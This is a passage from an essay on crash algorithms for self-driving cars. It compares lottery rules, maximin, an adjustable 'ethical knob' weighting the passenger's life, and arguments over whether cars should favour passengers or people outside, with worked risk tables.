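In the running example the coin has to be slightly biased, because the two manoeuvres are not mirror images. Let *p* be the probability that the car swerves. The chances of survival are then:

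- Passenger: 0.99 − 0.98*p*
- Each pedestrian: 0.05 + 0.94*p*

These are equal when *p* = 0.94/1.92, or about 0.49, which gives all five people a survival chance of about 0.51. Swerving more often would reduce the passenger's chance below that, and swerving less often would do the same to the pedestrians' chances.

Braking leaves the worst-off people with a 0.05 chance of survival, while the lottery leaves nobody with less than a 0.51 chance. Leben's own principle, maximin, would therefore favour the lottery if applied to chances, by a margin more than ten times as large as the one that makes his car brake.

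Leben might insist that the program should judge each manoeuvre on its own, after the draw, when somebody's chance of survival has already dropped to 0.05 or 0.01. But he would have to explain why the draw doesn't count, since the pedestrian's 0.05 is also a chance that will soon resolve into life or death. A pedestrian offered a 0.51 chance of survival has little reason to care how much of it comes from the car's random number generator and how much from the physics of the collision.

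The lottery is the same whether there is one pedestrian or forty. Many people who sympathise with Taurek find this hard to accept, and some of them give each person one ticket instead. Bradley quotes Jens Timmermann's version, a wheel of fortune with a sector for every person in danger. The rescuer spins it, goes to save the winner, and then has a duty to save anyone else in the same place. Reich defends a similar two-stage lottery, which she takes from Ben Saunders. In the running example, four of the five tickets belong to pedestrians, so the car swerves with probability 0.8.

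| Rule | Probability of swerving | Passenger's survival chance | Each pedestrian's survival chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin over manoeuvres | 0 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| Equal greatest chance | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 2.55 |
| One ticket each | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 3.41 |
| Utilitarian | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.97 |

Compared with braking, both lotteries raise the lowest chance of survival and the number of survivors. Anyone drawn to Leben's rule out of concern for the person with the poorest prospects should probably prefer one of the lotteries.

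A programmer would have to choose carefully which manoeuvres to include in the draw. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a car about to hit a mother and her child. It can swerve one way and kill only the child, swerve the other way and kill only the mother, or carry on and kill both. A draw among all three would sometimes kill both for no reason, so they suggest restricting it to the manoeuvres that save the most lives. Taurek's principle has the same effect in this case, because leaving out the third manoeuvre raises the mother's and the child's chances of survival equally, from one in three to one in two.

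### The price of a lottery

The most obvious objection is that more people die. In each crash like the running example, the equal lottery leads to about 1.4 more expected deaths than always swerving. With forty pedestrians, it would leave about 21 expected survivors out of 41, compared with almost 40 if the car always swerved. Taurek would answer that this total isn't a loss to anybody. According to Reich, Scanlon objects that tossing a coin ignores the extra people, since the rescuer would do the same thing if they were not there. Reich replies that each of them has been compared with the lone stranger and found to have an equal claim. But she too thinks it would be wrong to toss a coin between one person and a million, so she prefers the weighted lottery.

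Bradley has a cleverer argument that suits cars particularly well. The Joker has captured three hostages and tells Batman that he will divide them at random into a pair and a single person. Batman must fill in a form choosing which group will live. At noon, before the division, he should choose the pair under Equal Greatest Chance, because this gives each hostage a two-thirds chance of living. The Joker then divides the hostages, loses the form, and at one o'clock asks Batman to fill in another. Under the same principle, Batman should now flip a coin. Yet he has learned nothing that he hadn't allowed for at noon, and Bradley thinks it absurd that he should change his answer. Timmermann's wheel is no better, because spinning it at noon lowers each hostage's chance to five-ninths, and if Batman waits until one o'clock to spin it, he has changed his mind since noon.

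Programmers write a collision rule long before anyone knows who will be in the car and who will be in the road. If everyone faced the same prospects at that point, they would all prefer the car that swerves, which gives them a 0.794 chance of survival, to the car that draws lots. Whoever turns out to be the passenger has had bad luck, but it is hard to see how anyone has wronged him. The argument is weaker to the extent that people, unlike the hostages, can predict which position they will be in.

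Timmermann replies that people might accept a slightly lower chance of survival so that their claim is never dismissed at the outset. With one ticket each, the reduction in the running example is considerable, because a randomly placed person's chance falls from 0.79 to 0.68. With forty pedestrians it falls only from 0.97 to 0.94. Bradley answers that Timmermann has given no reason to think it rational to accept any reduction, however small. Bradley may be asking too much, since people do make sacrifices for symbolic recognition in other parts of life, but few would accept an 11-point increase in the risk of death for it.

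Any argument from ignorance of one's position may also justify too much. Frances Kamm, whom Bradley discusses, objects that people behind a veil would also approve of killing one healthy bystander to save five. Bradley replies that if such a killing is wrong, it is just as wrong at noon as at one o'clock, so its wrongness gives Batman no reason to change his answer. He thinks saving the pair is the correct decision, as well as the one anyone ignorant of their position would choose. It is harder to say whether a car that swerves is saving people or killing someone. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2018) criticises an attempt to derive harm minimisation from self-interest and ignorance of one's place in a future accident for overlooking the difference between people involved in the accident and people who are not. A bystander on the pavement could raise this objection to a car that swerved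 into her. The passenger in the running example has a weaker objection, because he is riding in the vehicle that is causing the danger.

The public might also not accept a car that draws lots. Paulo and his co-authors asked 102 people about cars with faulty brakes that had to kill one of two people, who differed in age, sex or social status. Participants could choose a victim or take a third option that ignored these differences. They took the third option 67 per cent of the time when it was to choose at random, and 76 per cent of the time when it was for the car to stay on course. Paulo and colleagues suggest that staying on course is more attractive because nobody deliberately decides to kill. They also think that earlier studies, in which people objected less to random killing than to targeted killing, reflect a preference for impartiality more than for chance.

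So some people are uneasy, but two-thirds is not a low figure. The survey can't settle the matter for the running example, because every scenario had one person on each side. People who would accept a random choice between a man and a woman might well refuse one between one person and four.

### Recognising everyone's interests

In *Recognize Everyone's Interests*, the business ethicist Tobey Scharding considers four options for a car that must kill someone: kill fewer people, protect passengers, show equal concern for survival, or recognise everyone's interests. In the running example, the car would swerve to kill fewer people or brake to protect its passengers. Equal concern for survival suggests a lottery like Taurek's.

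Scharding prefers the fourth option. She argues that it is wrong to kill a smaller group instead of a larger one only because it is smaller, since this disrespects the humanity of the people in it. Her rule would probably also kill the smaller group, but not simply because it is smaller. A lottery in which each person has one ticket would fit this description. The car would draw one of the five people at random and choose the manoeuvre that is better for that person. The pedestrians would usually win because there are four of them, but the program would never compare the sizes of the groups, and the passenger's interest in staying alive would count as much as anyone else's.

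This procedure meaningfully improves the passenger's chance of survival, from 0.01 to 0.21, while raising the expected number of deaths by a little over 0.5. With forty pedestrians in the road, his chance rises only to 0.03, while expected deaths rise by nearly 0.9. Iwao Hirose, one of the critics Reich answers, calls weighted lotteries deceptive when they offer the smaller side such a slight chance. Reich says that such a lottery is merely realistic, and that equal consideration doesn't have to produce equal outcomes. A utilitarian could say the same about a policy of always swerving, since it also treats the passenger as one person among forty-one.

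## How can a single setting run from altruism to egoism?

The utilitarian rule, maximin and the lotteries all give a passenger's life the same weight as a pedestrian's. The altruist and egoist rules weight the two differently, and a programmer can write both rules as one formula with an adjustable weight on the passenger. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) propose letting the passenger adjust this weight with a dial before the journey. The software would apply that setting if a collision became unavoidable.

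They saw problems with giving the choice to anyone else. If the law imposed an impartial rule on every car, many people might refuse to ride in one, and the overall gain in road safety would be lost. If manufacturers chose, they would compete for passengers by protecting passengers. Gogoll and Müller, however, argue that leaving the choice to owners leads to results society does not want.

### Three positions

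The simplest dial has three modes. In altruist mode the car always sacrifices its passengers to save people outside, in egoist mode it always does the reverse, and in impartial mode it minimises deaths. Contissa and colleagues apply these modes to three scenarios from a 2016 paper by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, assuming at first that the outcome of each manoeuvre is certain.

| Who dies | Altruist | Impartial | Egoist |
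|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians if the car stays on course, one passer-by if it swerves | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |
| One pedestrian if the car stays on course, its passenger if it swerves | Swerve | Preset default or random choice | Stay on course |
| Several pedestrians if the car stays on course, its passenger if it swerves | Swerve | Swerve | Stay on course |

The dial makes no difference in the first scenario, because the passenger is safe either way. Contissa and colleagues think the car should save the greater number in that case. A human driver who stayed on course could say she had let people die rather than killed anyone, but someone who decides in advance what a car will do has chosen the result whether it swerves or stays on course.

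In these scenarios, the altruist and impartial modes differ only when there is one life on each side. They would differ far more in a full car. With four passengers and one pedestrian in the road, an impartial car would hit the pedestrian, while an altruist car would kill all four passengers. Whoever sets the dial therefore chooses for everyone in the car. Contissa and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, since a parent could change the setting when a child is on board. They also suggest that egoist mode could cover the passenger's family.

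### A sliding weight

The outcomes of real crashes are uncertain, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a dial with a continuous scale. Its position, *x*, is the weight of a passenger's life and runs from 0 to 1. The weight of a life outside the car is 1 − *x*. For each manoeuvre *m*, the software multiplies each person's probability of death by that person's weight and adds up the results:

$$H(m)=x\sum_{\text{passengers}}P(\text{death}\mid m)+(1-x)\sum_{\text{others}}P(\text{death}\mid m)$$

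The car takes the manoeuvre with the smaller total. (Contissa and colleagues mostly use a simpler version, in which each manoeuvre endangers only the people inside or only the people outside.)

In their example the dial is at 0.6, which makes the passenger's life count 1.5 times as much as a pedestrian's. Swerving would kill the passenger with a probability of 0.5, and staying on course would kill a pedestrian with a probability of 0.9. The car chooses the option with the lower score. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying on course scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 0.7, staying on course would score 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although an impartial car would still swerve. With four passengers and two pedestrians at the original risks, swerving scores 1.20 and staying on course 0.72, so the car stays on course, as an impartial car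 would.

In the running example, both manoeuvres carry some risk for everyone. It is easiest to give each pedestrian a weight of 1 and call the passenger weight *w*, which equals *x*/(1 − *x*) on the dial:

- Brake: 0.01*w* + (4 × 0.95) = 0.01*w* + 3.80
- Swerve: 0.99*w* + (4 × 0.01) = 0.99*w* + 0.04

The two scores are equal when 0.98*w* = 3.76, or *w* ≈ 3.84. Above that weight the car brakes and probably kills the four pedestrians. The switching point on the dial is 3.84/4.84, or about 0.79.

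| Dial position | Passenger weight | Score for braking | Score for swerving | Manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full altruism) | 0 | 3.800 | 0.040 | Swerve |
| 0.50 (impartial) | 1 | 1.905 | 0.515 | Swerve |
| 0.70 | 2.33 | 1.147 | 0.705 | Swerve |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.768 | 0.800 | Brake |
| 1 (full egoism) | No upper limit | 0.010 | 0.990 | Brake |

Each pedestrian adds about 0.96 to the passenger weight at which the car switches. The switching point on the dial is 0.49 (just below the impartial position) for one pedestrian, 0.66 for two, 0.91 for ten and 0.97 for forty. A passenger who chooses 0.80 has in effect decided that the car should protect him at the expense of four pedestrians but not five.

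Few passengers would realise from looking at the dial that their weight rises faster as they turn it towards egoism. Turning it from 0.50 to 0.60 raises the passenger weight from 1 to 1.5, but turning it half as far, from 0.90 to 0.95, raises the weight from 9 to 19. At 0.99 it is 99. A display showing how many other people's lives together count as much as the passenger's would be clearer, though it might make the device harder to sell.

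### Impartial between whom?

A passenger weight of 1 makes the car impartial between people inside and outside, but the car is utilitarian only if its software also adds up everyone's risks. Contissa and colleagues consider Leben's rule as an alternative to adding them. They imagine a car that can stay on course, with a 0.9 probability of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 0.6 probability of killing each of three passers-by. A utilitarian car stays on course because that leads to 0.9 expected deaths instead of 1.8, while a car following Leben's rule swerves because nobody's risk of death is then above 0.6.

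They find the swerve counterintuitive for much the same reason Harsanyi would: it doubles the risk of death, from 0.225 to 0.45, for someone with an equal chance of being any of the four people. They have slightly more sympathy for the rule when the injuries are certain and differ in severity, for example when the car must choose between one person losing the use of both legs and three people each losing the use of one leg. Even then, they call the conclusion that the car should swerve "very debatable".

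A programmer could still combine the dial with Leben's rule by weighting the passenger's risk and then comparing only the largest weighted risk under each manoeuvre. In the running example, the largest weighted risk is 0.95 for braking and, at settings near the middle of the dial, 0.99*w* for swerving. The car would brake whenever the passenger weight was above 0.96, however many pedestrians were in the road. At a dial setting of 0.48, just below the middle, it would hit the wall to spare a single pedestrian. With a dial that adds up the risks, the car's choice at least depends on how many people might die.

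### The ends of the dial

With the dial at 0.95, the passenger's life counts 19 times as much as a pedestrian's. If staying on course will certainly kill a pedestrian and swerving carries a 10 per cent risk of killing the passenger, the weighted expected harm is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 for swerving and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for staying on course, so the car stays on course and kills the pedestrian. Contissa and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the passenger's life counts 99 times as much and swerving carries a 2 per cent risk. The car still stays on course, though swerving would leave everybody alive in 98 cases out of 100.

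When the car must choose between putting one passenger at risk of death and certainly killing one pedestrian, it kills the pedestrian if the passenger's risk is above 1/*w*. That threshold is about 5 per cent at a weight of 19 and 1 per cent at 99. Under full egoism, any risk to the passenger is enough, even one in a billion. Under full altruism, the car accepts the passenger's certain death to spare a pedestrian a one-in-a-billion risk.

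The formula also fails at both ends of the dial. At full egoism, people outside the car have a weight of zero, so if the passenger is safe either way, hitting one pedestrian scores the same as hitting ten. But Contissa and colleagues say the car should always save more people in such cases. At full altruism, the passenger has a weight of zero, so on an empty road, steering into a hedge scores the same as steering into a tree. Programmers could fix this with a tie-break or by stopping the dial just short of each end.

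Contissa and colleagues propose a legal limit on the egoist end of the dial, set by regulators or courts in each legal system. They think that if a manufacturer sold a dial that went past the limit, both the manufacturer and the passenger who used it should be liable, a point they credit to the philosopher Patrick Lin.

They don't suggest a figure, and finding one would be difficult. A legislature might decide that a risk of less than 10 per cent to the passenger never justifies certainly killing someone, and cap the passenger weight at 10. That would rule out the case with the 2 per cent risk. But in a crash like the running example, the car could still drive into up to ten pedestrians to save its passenger. To protect even four, the cap would have to be below 3.84. The car would then also have to accept a risk to the passenger of up to about 26 per cent to avoid certainly killing one pedestrian.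 The cap controls both how small a risk the passenger may refuse and how many people may die for him, and lawmakers may well have separate views on the two.

### Necessity, compensation and premiums

Much of the case for the dial is legal. Many countries' criminal law has a defence of necessity, which can excuse someone who harms another person to escape a danger. According to Contissa and colleagues, the details vary, but the defence commonly requires that the offender face a present danger of serious bodily harm that he did not voluntarily cause and cannot otherwise avoid, and that his response be proportionate to that danger.

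In their view, a human driver who stays on course to save her own life can plead necessity whether she kills one pedestrian or several, provided she did not help to create the danger. A programmer who wrote the same behaviour into a car would be in a weaker position, because his own life is not at risk. Legal systems disagree about whether necessity covers a person who sacrifices one stranger to save another, but Contissa and colleagues think no jurisdiction would accept the programmer's choice if the car killed several pedestrians to save one passenger. If the passenger herself had selected egoist mode, she would answer for the same behaviour by the car, and she might have the same defence as a driver because her own life would be at stake.

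The argument is weakest on the requirement of a present danger, because a passenger who sets the dial in her driveway isn't in any. Contissa and colleagues mention in her support that she foresaw the danger when she made her choice. Yet where the passenger is safe either way, they hold that choosing in advance removes the excuse of having merely let people die. It is hard to see why it should remove one excuse and not the other. A court might well think that someone who had time to reflect is less excusable than a driver who had half a second.

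In lecture slides also titled *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor illustrate necessity with two mountaineers hanging from a fraying rope. The rope can't hold both for long, so the upper climber cuts the lower one loose. This example gives limited support to egoist mode, because the lower climber would soon have died anyway, while the pedestrians in the running example would almost certainly live if the car swerved.

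Proportionality also limits the necessity defence. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the defence could apply when the passenger faces only a 2 per cent risk and the pedestrian's death is certain.

Even a successful defence would protect the passenger only from criminal punishment. She might still have to compensate the victims or their families, normally through her insurance. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more or offer less cover to people who choose egoist settings, because those settings increase the risk to everyone outside the car.

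The extra charge for the egoist setting might be small. Suppose, for illustration, that a car has a one-in-a-million chance each year of being in a crash like the running example, and that each death outside the car costs its insurer £2 million. Braking instead of swerving adds 3.76 expected pedestrian deaths, so a fair surcharge would be about £7.50 a year. The setting would also protect the passenger only slightly, reducing their yearly risk of death by about one in a million. Still, many people would probably pay £7.50 without much thought.

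### Letting the setting evolve

In their slides, Contissa and colleagues ask what would happen if everyone chose the most self-protective setting. They compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource by each following their own interest. To investigate, they simulated 1,000 cars, each starting with a random dial position, over 1,000 generations. In each generation, the program ran 1,000 accidents, for example with one passenger on board and one pedestrian in the road, and the cars then adjusted their settings based on experience.

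The simulation is based on the public goods game, an experiment in which players decide how many of their tokens to put into a pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players, including those who gave nothing. In the simulation, the public good is road safety, and a car contributes to it by being altruistic. The aim was to find the setting that gave the highest payoff both to individuals and to the group.

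The preliminary results depended on the penalty for a car's choices, such as a fine, a higher premium or a bad conscience. When the penalty was low, the population quickly became egoist. At a medium penalty it settled more slowly, and at a fairly high one it became altruist. This pattern is expected in a model whose agents respond to payoffs, and the slides don't say what would count as a high penalty on a real road. But the low-penalty result suggests that insurance premiums alone may not restrain passengers if the increases are small.

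In later work, the car makes more of the decision. *A genetic approach to the ethical knob* (Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues, 2020) describes cars that learn where to set the dial from their experience of collisions, seeking a compromise between the passenger's moral preferences and society's values. Each simulated car has a neural network, a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Iacca and colleagues set these numbers with a genetic algorithm instead of the usual method of correcting them step by step. The algorithm starts with a varied population of networks, keeps those that score best and combines them to produce the next generation.

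cartabinaria's *Lesson 5_Ethical_Knob*, a set of student notes from a lecture by Andrea Loreggia, one of the paper's authors, explains how this alters the meaning of the dial. In 2017 its position showed how much passengers valued their own lives relative to other people's. In the new version, it shows the car's own assessment of how much the two sides matter in a particular situation. The passenger's moral attitude is one input among several, along with the number of pedestrians and how badly each person might be hurt.

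The networks start out behaving at random, and each car is scored only by comparison with the rest of the population. A car that turns when the average car would go straight earns a reward, because turning is supposed to reduce the risk of deaths by more than the average car does. A car that goes straight when the average car would turn receives a penalty, but going straight in a population of egoists carries none. Turning can also increase the risk. With one pedestrian in the running example, swerving raises the expected number of deaths from 0.96 to 1.00.

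This version also weakens the legal argument for the dial. Contissa and colleagues thought the passenger could plead necessity because she had chosen how much weight to give her own life. If a network sets that weight in each emergency, with her attitude as only one of its inputs, the choice is much less clearly hers.

Researchers have used similar settings outside emergencies. *Agent-Based Evolutionary Dynamics for Mixed Autonomy Weaving Ramps* (2026) models how cars choose lanes where traffic joining a road has to cross paths with traffic leaving it. Instead of the dial, it uses an angle that runs from 0 degrees for a fully selfish car to 90 degrees for a fully altruistic one. Lane choices that burden drivers less become more common over time. An altruistic setting is much easier to accept there because nobody has to risk their life for it.

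### Different settings on the same road

If passengers could choose, altruist and egoist cars would share the road, and pedestrians might change their behaviour in response. In *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*, Yoo and Slavkovik study a pedestrian deciding whether to cross illegally in front of a self-driving car. If every car reliably stops for her, she can always step out, and traffic suffers. They find that the right mix of cars that prioritise people outside and cars that prioritise passengers prevents pedestrians from exploiting the cars that reliably stop.

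Suppose the pedestrian gains 1 by crossing first, gains nothing by waiting and loses 100 in a collision. If outsider-first cars stop for her and passenger-first cars do not, stepping out is worthwhile only when more than about 99 per cent of cars are outsider-first, so a few per cent of passenger-first cars would keep her on the pavement.

This works only if the pedestrian can't tell which kind of car is coming. But Yoo and Slavkovik also hope manufacturers will advertise the principles their cars follow, and a pedestrian who recognised an outsider-first model could then step out in front of it as confidently as before. Their passenger-first car is also more aggressive than egoist mode on the dial. It would risk a minor collision with the pedestrian to avoid the delay of stopping, whereas the dial covers only the trade-off between one person's risk of death and another's.

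Yoo and Slavkovik also cite experiments by de Melo and colleagues, in which people made fairer and more cooperative decisions when they programmed a car in advance than when they decided in real time. If that holds for life-and-death decisions, passengers who set a dial before a journey might choose less selfish positions than their reactions in an emergency would suggest.

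## Should a car put its passengers first, or the people outside?

A self-driving car has no interests of its own to put first or give up. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, attribute the motive behind a car's choices to its developers, who don't personally face the risks they distribute. So an "egoist" car favors its maker's customer, and an "altruist" car sacrifices that customer's safety for people outside.

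Giving up your own life is morally very different from giving up someone else's. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a bystander watching a runaway trolley head towards five workers. The bystander can turn it onto a track where it will kill one other worker, or onto a track where it will kill her. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, Thomson thought it would be admirable for the bystander to turn the trolley towards herself, but that she has no duty to. Thomson thought turning it towards the other worker would be wrong, because he would be the one to die for the bystander's good deed.

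An engineer who writes the altruist rule puts the harm on passengers, while one who writes the egoist rule puts it on pedestrians. The bystander in the trolley problem can choose not to intervene, but a programmer has no such option, because a car that holds its lane is also following a rule. So anyone who wants to favour one side needs a reason for treating passengers and outsiders differently.

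### Who chose the rule?

The labels fit best when an adult travels alone and has chosen the setting herself, for instance with the dial that Contissa and colleagues propose. The philosopher Jason Millar supports this kind of choice with what he calls the tunnel problem. A self-driving car is approaching a tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child wanders into its path. The car can hit the child, or hit the tunnel wall and kill its occupant. An article on Robohub compares this to end-of-life decisions in medicine, where it is generally wrong to impose answers to deeply personal moral questions on others.

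The philosopher Roger Crisp discusses the case in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem*. One of his readers offers a better medical comparison, in which two patients need the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it. A patient who refuses treatment risks only her own life, but a passenger who chooses the egoist setting also decides what happens to the child. A passenger's choice can therefore justify the altruist setting much more easily than the egoist one.

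Another reader asks what happens if the person in the car is also a child. Neither child chose to be in danger, and it seems unfair that one should die merely for being in the car instead of on the road. A parent can choose to die for a stranger but has little authority to make that choice for a daughter, so the altruist setting loses the consent that made it acceptable. The child in the car still has no priority over the child in the road, since they are equally innocent.

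In a robotaxi, the company chooses the rule, and the passenger may not know what it is. Research Outreach suggests that people may feel more distant from what a rented car or taxi does than from what their own car does, and that they may think a car acting as their servant has a duty to protect them. Apart from how people feel, it matters morally that the company has taken money to carry the passenger safely. The company could state its rule before the passenger books, but her agreement would mean less if she had no other way to travel. If companies sold altruist rides at a discount, poorer passengers would take more of the risk.

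### The case for the passengers

Fortune (2016) reported that Mercedes had decided to give passengers' lives more weight than bystanders'. Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes argued that crashes are so chaotic that the software should prioritise the lives it most directly controls. The policy would also suit buyers, since Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people would rather ride in cars that protect their passengers.

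Control matters, but a car can account for it without favouring anyone. If the software is unsure that swerving will save the pedestrians, it should lower its estimate of their chance of survival. In the running example that estimate is 0.99, and an impartial car would still swerve if it were only 0.30. Von Hugo's argument supports protecting the passenger when the benefit to others is very doubtful, which a utilitarian car would do anyway.

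A stronger argument is that a carrier, such as a bus company, owes its passengers more care than it owes strangers, because they have paid for the journey and can't protect themselves while someone else controls the vehicle. But a special duty to protect someone rarely includes permission to harm others. A bodyguard, for example, may not shield his client by pulling a stranger in front of her. American product liability law doesn't obviously favour customers either. LexBlog notes that its risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits, doesn't distinguish between occupants' safety and the public's. A carrier's duty could reasonably settle a tie between a passenger and a pedestrian, but it doesn't explain why the car may run over four people.

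Defenders of the egoist rule can also appeal to self-preservation. Many people think a driver may stay on course to save her own life, even if they would admire her for swerving. A manufacturer can't claim this permission for itself, but it might claim to act for the passenger, as a bodyguard does. However, the passenger can delegate only what she may do herself, and someone in a moving car has a weak claim to self-defence against the people it is about to hit.

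### Who brings the danger?

*The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (McMahan 2005) describes a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control through bad luck and heads for a pedestrian. She can save herself only by blowing up the car with the driver inside. McMahan thinks this would not wrong him. The driver isn't to blame, but he chose to set "a couple of tons of steel rolling" for his own purposes, knowing that it carried a tiny risk to others. McMahan calls him liable, meaning that because of how he acted, harming him would not wrong him, even if he doesn't deserve the harm.

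McMahan admits that the moral difference between the driver and the pedestrian is slight, since the pedestrian could have stayed at home. The difference decides who should bear the harm only because the harm can't be divided between them. If the pedestrian could save both lives by accepting a minor injury, she might have to accept it.

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen extends this reasoning from self-defence to the design of self-driving cars. He thinks that when someone's voluntary choice creates a danger and somebody has to suffer for it, it is unfair for the harm to fall on an innocent third party. He concludes that designers should, by default, place the higher risk of harm on the car's user.

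Putting the people outside first is only a default, because they can cause the danger too. In Kauppinen's example, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of Ricky's truck. She can hit them or steer onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she must not steer towards Sven, even though that would endanger one person instead of three, because the students' recklessness forced the choice on her.

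The four pedestrians in the running example have a weaker claim against the passenger if they were playing a dangerous game than if someone pushed them into the road. The car's software probably won't be able to distinguish the two cases. Kauppinen thinks humans are better at such quick judgements, and sees this as a reason to restrict self-driving cars where they mix with human drivers and pedestrians. Kauppinen seems to overestimate human drivers, who can rarely tell in half a second why somebody is in the road.

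Pedestrians also benefit from traffic, which brings their shopping and takes them to hospital. But unlike the passenger, they usually gain nothing from the particular journey that endangers them. This supports a passenger weight below 1, perhaps 0.9. With one passenger and one pedestrian, the car in the running example swerves at any weight below 0.96, so a weight of 0.9 protects the pedestrian. With two passengers, it swerves only below 0.48, so the same weight protects the passengers. This fits the moral difference between them, which is enough to decide between nearly equal harms but too slight to justify sacrificing several passengers for one pedestrian.

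People outside are also less well protected. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) notes that pedestrians and cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of severe injuries and deaths, and cites an official US figure of 7,522 pedestrian deaths. This is a good reason to reject the egoist rule, which would add to their disadvantage. It is a weaker reason to adopt the altruist rule, because the payoff table already accounts for their lack of protection. A pedestrian's chance of survival is only 0.05 partly because she has no steel frame around her, so giving her extra weight for that would count it twice.

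### Risk without consent

Putting passengers first can shift risk onto other people long before a crash. Menon and Alexander describe a self-driving car that drives closer to a small car on its left than to a truck on its right, because hitting the small car would be safer for the self-driving car's passengers. A different design would keep closer to the truck, whose driver is better protected. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) similarly argues that minimising risk from the car's own perspective can increase the risk to other road users.

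Menon and Alexander want developers to tell pedestrians as well as passengers when a design favours passengers, so that both can give informed consent. Disclosure would be useful, especially to regulators, but a pedestrian who objects to the design can do little except stay away from roads. Menon and Alexander acknowledge that nobody asked pedestrians to consent to human drivers either, and that pedestrians don't know how selfish those drivers are. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a driver's panicked reaction is easier to forgive than a policy that a company had time to consider and installed in every car it sold.

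### Automated and human-driven cars

Some of the people outside a self-driving car will be in human-driven cars. They too have set a heavy vehicle in motion, so the argument about who brings the danger doesn't clearly favor them over the self-driving car's passengers. Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, proposes that manufacturers distribute risk as equally as possible among everyone motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a morally compelling reason not to. Reducing total harm is such a reason and takes precedence, so his principle doesn't recommend making everyone worse off for the sake of equality.

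In one of Berkey's examples, a human-driven car carrying two people swerves to avoid an animal and stops partly across the opposite lane. A self-driving sport utility vehicle (SUV) with one occupant can't stop in time and has three options.

| SUV's manoeuvre | Risk to its occupant | Risk to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane and hit the car | 10% chance of a moderately serious injury | The car's passenger almost certainly dies, and its driver is very likely to suffer a moderate to serious injury |
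| Swerve into a concrete wall | 2% chance of death, 30% chance of a serious injury | None |
| Swerve across the other lane | 10% chance of a minor injury | 63% chance that an approaching truck swerves and kills both people in the car |

An SUV following the egoist rule would cross the other lane, leading to about 1.26 expected deaths, compared with 0.02 if it hit the wall. It might never touch another vehicle. Berkey points out that a self-driving car can make an accident worse without strictly being part of it. A company that counted only collisions involving its own cars would miss these deaths, so its safety record might look excellent.

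In his other main example, a human-driven bus strays into a self-driving car's lane on a cliffside road. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the bus will go over the cliff, killing all 31 people on board. If the car drives into the cliff wall instead, its single occupant has a 10 per cent risk of death. Assuming that staying in lane is safe for the occupant, and ignoring the small remaining risk to the bus, the car would stay in its lane only if the passenger weight were more than about 280.

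Berkey is particularly concerned that passenger priority would move risk from richer people to poorer ones, because the first owners of self-driving cars will probably be richer than the people still driving ordinary ones. He imagines egoist cars that have 70 per cent fewer accidents than human-driven cars, but in crashes between the two kinds, people in the human-driven cars die five times as often. He finds this unacceptable if the manufacturers could have shared the risk more equally without increasing the total. One expert interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) similarly thought that pedestrians and vehicle occupants should receive the same consideration, whether or not they own a vehicle.

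Owners might reply that they have made the roads safer and so deserve a larger share of the benefit. Berkey would accept this to some extent if everyone could afford to switch. Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, go further and argue that, under plausible conditions, driving a standard car will become comparable to driving drunk. If self-driving cars became cheap, a person who insisted on driving would be creating an unnecessary danger, and it would be easier to defend giving passengers some priority over that person. Cheap robotaxis could bring that about sooner. Even then, the argument would not justify giving passengers priority over pedestrians, who endanger nobody by walking.

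Few people think it wrong to sell large SUVs, which protect their occupants by putting others at greater risk. Berkey answers that this should trouble us too. He gives more weight to the objection that even egoist self-driving cars might make everyone safer than they are now. He would accept such cars if the only alternative were no self-driving cars, but he doubts that it is, because buyers could learn that a car with a fairer rule would still be much safer for them than driving themselves. His argument therefore depends on how well manufacturers can persuade their customers.

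It also places a duty on manufacturers that is oddly easy to undo. Berkey thinks no company may be the first to sell cars that prioritize passengers. Once one company has done so, it is probably permissible for the others to follow, since holding back would no longer affect how risk is shared. He would prefer a legal requirement, which would still bind the other companies after one violated it.

### Bystanders

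Supporters of the altruist rule sometimes argue that nobody may be used to save someone else. This argument, like Kant's version of the principle, doesn't help the four pedestrians, because braking kills them without using them. It would apply if the car aimed at a pedestrian to soften its own impact. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, by the philosophers Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White, gives a better argument on behalf of someone standing on the pavement.

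Hübner and White compare harm minimisation to John Harris's "survival lottery", in which a computer selects a healthy person at random and doctors kill her to give her organs to several patients. Self-interested people who didn't know their future positions would apparently support the lottery, as they would the killing in Kamm's objection. Hübner and White conclude that a car should minimise harm among the people involved in the danger, but must not drive into anyone uninvolved, even to reduce the number of deaths.

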